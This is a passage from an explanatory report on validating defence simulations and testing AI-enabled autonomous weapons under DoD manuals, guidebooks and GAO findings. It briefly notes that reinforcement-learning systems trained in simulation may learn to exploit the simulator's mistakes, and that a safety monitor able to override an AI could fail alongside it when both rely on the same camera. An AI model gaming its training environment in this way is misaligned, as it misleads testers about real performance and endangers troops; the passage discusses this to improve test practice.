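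X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Fisher's method combines the p-values from n shots into a statistic X, which is −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms. If the simulation is right, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Suppose four shots have p-values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12. None is significant alone, but X is 15.9 and the combined p-value is about 0.04, which is evidence against the simulation. However, the test assumes the simulation is right unless the data show otherwise, and a single condition with a very low p-value can dominate the result.

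When even less data is available, the Department of Defense manual allows other kinds of evidence. Testers may break a simulation into parts, then validate each part and all the connections between them. The Common Infrared Countermeasures program, whose laser jammer protects aircraft, is one example. According to McGinnity, one laboratory tested how the system tracked real threat signals, and another used real missile seekers. On an open-air range, testers used devices that imitate a missile's exhaust plume. Analysts then combined the results, using identical starting conditions, to follow an engagement from detection to jamming.

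The manual lists further options:

- *Sensitivity analysis.* Analysts change an input and check that the output changes by a reasonable amount. The radar simulation without a horizon would fail this check.
- *Comparison with a better model.* A simpler simulation can borrow credibility from a more detailed one, but it may also share its errors.
- *Expert review.* Specialists judge whether the results are plausible, which works best for effects they already understand.

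These methods are good at finding mistakes, but they rarely show how large the remaining error is. The guidebook's scoring system, called model validation levels, ranks them lower. It scores the evidence behind a simulation from 1, for expert judgment, to 9, for data from real operations. Laboratory tests of components score 3, and live tests of the system score 8. A simulation can't score higher than the best evidence used to validate it, so one validated only by expert judgment gets at most a 1.

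The manual's guidance therefore only partly resolves the objection. A program with few live trials may still have useful evidence, but it can't claim as much precision as a program with many.

### Extrapolation

In the 2016 DOT&E memo, Gilmore warned that extrapolation is "extremely dangerous" in domains where the key physical effects, timelines or threats differ significantly from those in which testers validated the simulation. Estimating detection range at 7,000 meters from flights at 6,000 and 8,000 is much less risky, even though 7,000 meters is also untested.

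The statistics do not show whether a simulation is accurate under conditions that the live tests did not cover. In the radar example, five hundred more high-altitude flights would narrow the confidence interval and make the simulation look even better, but would not improve its prediction for a sea-skimming missile.

The Department of Defense manual tells planners to collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. This favors trials near the edges of the envelope, even if trials in the middle are easier to arrange. The manual allows some extrapolation based on physical law or other well-established knowledge, as long as the program understands the simulation's limitations and quantifies the uncertainty.

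The horizon is a good candidate. A standard formula gives the 31 kilometers in the radar example from the heights of the antenna and the missile in meters:

4.12 × (√20 + √10) ≈ 31

A team that added this formula to the simulation would have a sound reason to trust the new prediction more than the old one. It would still need to allow for other effects near the sea surface, such as layers of humid air that can carry radar waves beyond the normal horizon and reflections from the water that can strengthen or weaken the echo. The team would learn how much these effects matter from low-altitude flights, so physical law can support a limited extrapolation but can't replace the trials.

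### Statistical and systematic error

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far a simulation's results may be from the truth, and why. The manual divides the sources of error into two kinds. Statistical error comes from random variation, and more samples reduce it. Systematic error is an unknown but constant mistake in a measurement or simulation, which collecting more samples does not reduce.

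In the infrared sensor example, the observed difference has three components:

observed difference = simulation bias − measurement bias + random error

Suppose the test range's instruments overstate every distance by 2 kilometers. The true live average is then 38 kilometers rather than 40, and the simulation's bias is 5 kilometers rather than 3. More trials would reduce the random error but not the instrument error, so the team would become more confident in the wrong answer. To find the mistake, someone would have to check the instruments against a different source.

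The guidebook and the manual seem to contradict each other because they describe different quantities. One passage in the guidebook states that more samples describe statistical uncertainty better but do not reduce it. This is true of the variation in individual detection ranges, which will have a standard deviation of 6 kilometers however many trials there are. The manual describes the uncertainty in the live average, which falls from about 1.7 kilometers with 12 trials to 0.9 with 48.

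For a crew, the variation between individual cases may matter more than the average. In one of the guidebook's examples, a missile warning system must hand off a threat to the countermeasures within 500 milliseconds at least 99% of the time. In an invented test of 22 runs, the upper confidence limit for the average time exceeded 500 milliseconds in two runs. A tolerance interval, which covers a stated share of individual results, exceeded 500 milliseconds in four.

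Some uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Suppose intelligence analysts know only that a new high-flying enemy aircraft has a radar cross-section between 0.1 and 1 square meter. The ship radar would detect it somewhere between 95 and 169 kilometers away. Better intelligence could narrow that range, but more simulation runs can't.

For such cases, the Department of Defense recommends nested sampling. Analysts pick one possible cross-section, run the simulation many times while randomly varying everything else, then repeat with other cross-sections. They report a range of probabilities, such as a 40% to 90% chance of detection by 120 kilometers, because a single figure would hide how much the result depends on the unknown cross-section. They then widen the range to account for numerical errors and for the differences they found between simulated and live results.

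The manual requires numerical estimates of statistical and systematic uncertainty, even where there are no live data for comparison. It suggests random simulation runs or a Fermi estimate, which is a rough calculation from educated guesses. The runs alone can give false confidence, because every run would contain the same omission, such as the missing horizon. If someone thought to do a rough calculation by hand, it would expose that error in a few minutes.

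## Simulations used to test autonomous and AI-enabled systems

A trained crew may notice that something is wrong when a radar gives a strange reading. An autonomous system has to respond without that help, so testers need to know how it behaves in far more situations than they can stage. Many such systems use machine learning, in which developers train a model on examples instead of writing rules for each decision. Developers usually can't tell from inspecting the trained model which situations will cause it to make errors.

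The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in a study of autonomy that conventional testing could never cover all possible inputs. It recommended simulating thousands of cases, then checking the extreme ones in the real world. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) quotes that recommendation. With this approach, more of the evidence comes from simulation, and live tests catch fewer of the simulation's errors.

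### What ten thousand perfect missions prove

Suppose an autonomous drone flies n missions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the record leaves possible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a drone completes 30 live missions without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 live missions without a failure, far more than most programs could afford. Ten thousand simulated missions without a failure lower it to about 0.03%.

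That last figure applies only to simulated missions. Suppose the sun dazzles the drone's camera in 5% of real missions, the drone always fails when this happens, and the simulation leaves out glare. The drone could complete a million simulated missions perfectly and still fail 5% of real ones, about 170 times the limit calculated from the 10,000 simulated missions. Live testing might also miss the problem. If glare occurs at random, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 live missions will include it, and testers who fly only around midday may never see it.

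Testers also can't easily validate the simulation by counting failures. A perfect record in 30 live missions is consistent with a failure rate of 0.03%, but a drone that failed 1% of the time would have a 74% chance of the same record. Testers learn more by comparing details of each mission with the simulation, such as when the drone detected an obstacle and how widely it steered around it. But close agreement on ordinary missions doesn't show that the simulation is right about rare ones.

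### How flawed input changes a decision

In these simulations, the AI acts on simulated camera images, radar returns or other sensor data. Its decisions change where the vehicle goes and therefore what the sensors detect next, so the effect of a small flaw can grow over a mission. Timing also matters. If the real sensor has a delay of a tenth of a second and the simulation omits it, a simulated drone flying at 20 meters per second starts to avoid each obstacle 2 meters earlier than the real one would.

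Machine-learning models can react to details of their input that a person would ignore, according to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook. An expert might therefore approve simulated images without noticing a detail that changes the AI's decision.

A drone project from November 2026 shows how much a simulation can leave out. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes guidance for a drone that takes off vertically and navigates without satellite signals. The developers tested it only in simulation. Their virtual sensors did not fully reproduce the effects of temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and they switched off simulated gyroscope drift. That omission bears directly on the ability being tested, because drift is a major source of navigation error when a drone has no satellite signal to correct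 it. The developers disclosed these limits and said they had not tested stalls or transitions between hovering and forward flight.

The software under test can also differ from the software in the field. A participant in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test autonomous driving, said that a model may behave differently after engineers convert and shrink it to run on a vehicle's computer. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), which presents a framework for simulating and deploying drones, attributes part of the gap between simulation and reality to the connections between separate pieces of software and hardware. More accurate simulated physics would not fix either problem. The AI guidebook favors running the system's actual software on its intended operating system and processors, because anything else could miss important failures.

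### Errors that training and testing share

Developers often use simulated data to train an AI as well as to test it. If their graphics software draws enemy trucks with slightly sharper edges than the rest of the scene, the model may learn to detect sharp edges instead of trucks. It would then score well on new images from the same software, where trucks also have sharp edges, but do badly on photographs of real trucks.

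Using several simulators can expose some of these errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes driving tests in three simulators. The researchers treated a failure as a real defect if it occurred in all three, and as invalid if it occurred in only some. This rule saves engineers from investigating false alarms. But if only one simulator included glare, the rule would discard a real failure caused by glare. For a weapon, a failure in a single simulator is a good reason to run a live test under the same conditions.

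### Abrupt changes and retraining

Testers can reliably estimate results between tested conditions only if similar conditions give similar results, which may not be true of a machine-learning model. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that small changes in a model's input may produce "chaotic changes in output," and that there is usually no theory to guarantee how the model will behave.

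Suppose testers vary five conditions, and the AI fails in a region that makes up 1% of the operational envelope. The rule of thumb of ten simulation runs per condition gives 50 runs. If the testers place them at random, there is a 61% chance that none will fall in that region, in which case a metamodel fitted to the results would probably predict success there. With 500 runs, the chance of missing the region drops below 1%. This is a strong reason to run many simulations of AI systems, provided that the simulated AI fails in the same regions as the real one. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, existing methods cannot validate the simulation in regions that have no live data and where behavior may change abruptly.

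Retraining an AI model, even on the same data, can produce a different model, so the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. It may also be affected by a flaw in the simulated images that did not affect the old version. A simulation that was good enough for testing one version can therefore give misleading results for the next, even if nobody has changed the simulation.

Evidence can also go out of date even if the AI doesn't change, for example if an enemy starts using a new kind of decoy. Kapusta and colleagues call for testers to revalidate AI systems periodically or after particular events.

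### How well simulated failures match real ones

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on self-driving vehicles, distinguishes two kinds of simulator error. A simulator can create false confidence by failing to reproduce real failures, or raise false alarms about failures that don't happen in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time. False confidence can lead the military to give troops a defective weapon, and it is harder to measure because someone first has to find the real failure.

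*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used fuzzing, which means feeding a system unexpected inputs, to look for faults in simulated small drones. Researchers then tried to reproduce six of the faults in field tests, and four reappeared. The other two, which involved the drones' virtual boundary and their failsafe, were false alarms caused by differences between the simulation and reality.

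Four matches out of six are consistent with a true match rate from about 22% to 96%. The researchers also started from failures in simulation, so the result doesn't indicate how many real failures the simulation would miss. But standard testing had missed several of the faults they confirmed in the field, which supports using simulation to search for problems.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares four ways of testing autonomous driving: pure simulation, a simulation connected to vehicle hardware, mixed reality and real driving. Mixed reality, which combines real sensor input with virtual elements, was the only alternative to real driving that reproduced the same failures. It also outperformed the other two alternatives on every measure. The result suggests that programs should keep real sensors in their tests wherever they can.

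These studies involved cars and small drones. In combat, an enemy will also try to jam or deceive the sensors, so the gap for weapons may well be wider.

### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Any simulation that supplements live data must go through verification, validation and accreditation under Manual 5000.102, as it would for a conventional weapon. The AI manual adds several requirements:

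- Validation must focus on how faithfully the simulation represents the system's performance and its environment.
- Testers must record the hardware and software configuration of live, virtual and constructive environments, which join real systems, people in simulators and computer-generated forces.
- Test plans must clearly identify which data are real and which are synthetic.
- The test strategy must include simulation, and a plan for validating it, to help evaluate rare and dangerous conditions.

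The manual also divides the AI's data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking its learning and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Assessing the trained model | Yes |
| Independent test | Evaluating operational performance | No |

(A "validation" dataset here helps developers tune an AI model. It has nothing to do with validating a simulation.)

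The independent test set can't share any item with the other three. It must represent operational conditions, include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. The test organizations withhold it from the developers, with help from a "trusted agent" that the program sets up.

These rules prevent an AI from passing by memorizing the test, but the training and test data can still share errors. The independent set may contain synthetic data, and the manual does not forbid testers to generate it with the software that produced the training data. Every test image of a truck could be new and still have the same artificially sharp edges as the training images. A careful reviewer might notice the shared source, because the test plan must explain how the datasets relate, including how their sources differ.

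The manual's requirements continue after fielding. The program manager sets criteria that trigger new operational tests, while the test organizations support monitoring and help detect "data drift," a change in the input the AI receives. The test organizations must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the AI. Repeated testing requires staff as well as data, and the testing office has far fewer staff than when it wrote the manual.

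### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI." The testing office promised to update the manual when test procedures for those types matured. The office had not done so by July 2026, although the Department of War had issued a new manual on cyber testing that February.

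In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It may need many attempts, so developers often train it in simulation, where it can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, even though errors shared by the training and test simulators are a particular danger for this type of AI.

The manual gives testers no method for generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and other content. It does list hallucinations, in which a model generates nonsense or unfaithful content, among the problems that test plans must address. The department's January 2026 AI strategy includes a project to give about 3 million civilian and military personnel access to advanced generative models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Much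 of that use will be office work that never needs an operational test, but the lack of a method matters more when a program builds such a model into a weapon or a command system.

The exclusion applies only to Manual 5000.101. A major weapon program that uses generative AI still needs a live operational test, and Manual 5000.102 still governs the simulations that support it. But testers lack official direction on questions specific to generative AI, such as how many different prompts to try.

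### What the 2025 guidebooks add

Two guidebooks from the Pentagon's research and engineering office partly fill the gap. They cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still working on a system, and they aren't binding rules for operational tests.

The February 2025 AI guidebook briefly discusses how to measure reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense left a fuller discussion, along with emerging issues in testing generative AI, to later editions. It also reported that no procedures or standards yet existed for accrediting machine-learning models themselves. A program could therefore test an AI model in an accredited battlefield simulation without an official standard for accrediting the model.

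To reduce the cost of realism, the guidebook suggests using a series of simulations. Testers use a detailed simulation and live tests to check the assumptions of simpler, faster simulations. The guidebook also suggests that a less detailed simulation of the AI could be enough for some systems if a separate monitor can override the AI and the monitor is simulated in detail.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, issued in September 2025, says that a validated monitor of this kind can also relax the evidence requirements for certifying a system. This is reasonable, since it may be easier to prove that a drone will turn back at a boundary than that every decision it makes inside that boundary will be sound. But the monitor must itself detect the danger, and if it relies on the same camera as the AI, both may fail when that camera is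 dazzled.

The autonomy guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement, and lists overreliance on simulated results as a risk. Testers alternate between large sets of simulated trials, which cover many conditions, and small sets of more realistic tests, which check whether identical trials give equivalent results. The guidebook recommends government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer.

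Simulating many missions may also take longer than planners expect. Some autonomy software runs properly only in real time, so a single simulator would have to run continuously for about 417 days to complete 10,000 one-hour missions. If the program could pay for 100 simulators, they could finish in just over four days.

One passage in the guidebook is less cautious and presents simulation as a way to address "all operational conditions and edge cases." No simulation can do that, because its builders can only include conditions they know about.

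### Digital twins and the case for more simulation

The arguments for more simulation include speed as well as coverage. In December 2025, GAO reported that 79 major programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver an initial capability. It wanted the Pentagon to copy leading companies, which repeatedly design, test and revise a product using digital twins, which are simulations of a particular system that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. The Army already simulates its vehicle test ranges, which lets testers repeat a trial many more times than they could on the ground and change the weather at will.

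GAO examined documents from eight weapon programs and found that none of their test plans considered using digital twins to support repeated rounds of development. Part of the problem is access to data and models. Air Force officials told GAO that they had sometimes needed an extra year of negotiations to get them from a contractor.

Nine of GAO's 13 recommendations mention digital twins. The Pentagon agreed with five of those nine and partly agreed with the other four. Its objections were more about where the rules belonged than about the technology. For example, it said test policy could not dictate what goes into a program's acquisition strategy, and the Navy wanted to wait for department-wide changes before revising its own policy. The Pentagon rejected only one recommendation outright, which was for the Navy to establish formal agreements on user feedback.

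DOT&E also wants more simulation. In its fiscal 2025 report, it wrote that live operational testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible." But it insisted on comparing simulated predictions with the results of physical tests, and a year earlier it had described a "critical need" to validate simulations with live data. GAO's proposal is consistent with this position because its digital twins were meant to support earlier and more frequent testing. A program that treated a digital twin as a reason to cancel live trials would conflict with DOT&E's position.

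Shared tools could make simulation cheaper. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each program doesn't have to build its own. But an error in those tools could then affect both developers' and testers' results. Using independent simulators, as the autonomy guidebook advises, reduces that risk but costs more. A compromise would be to share the basic models of terrain and weather while the test agency keeps its own scenarios and collects its own live sensor data.
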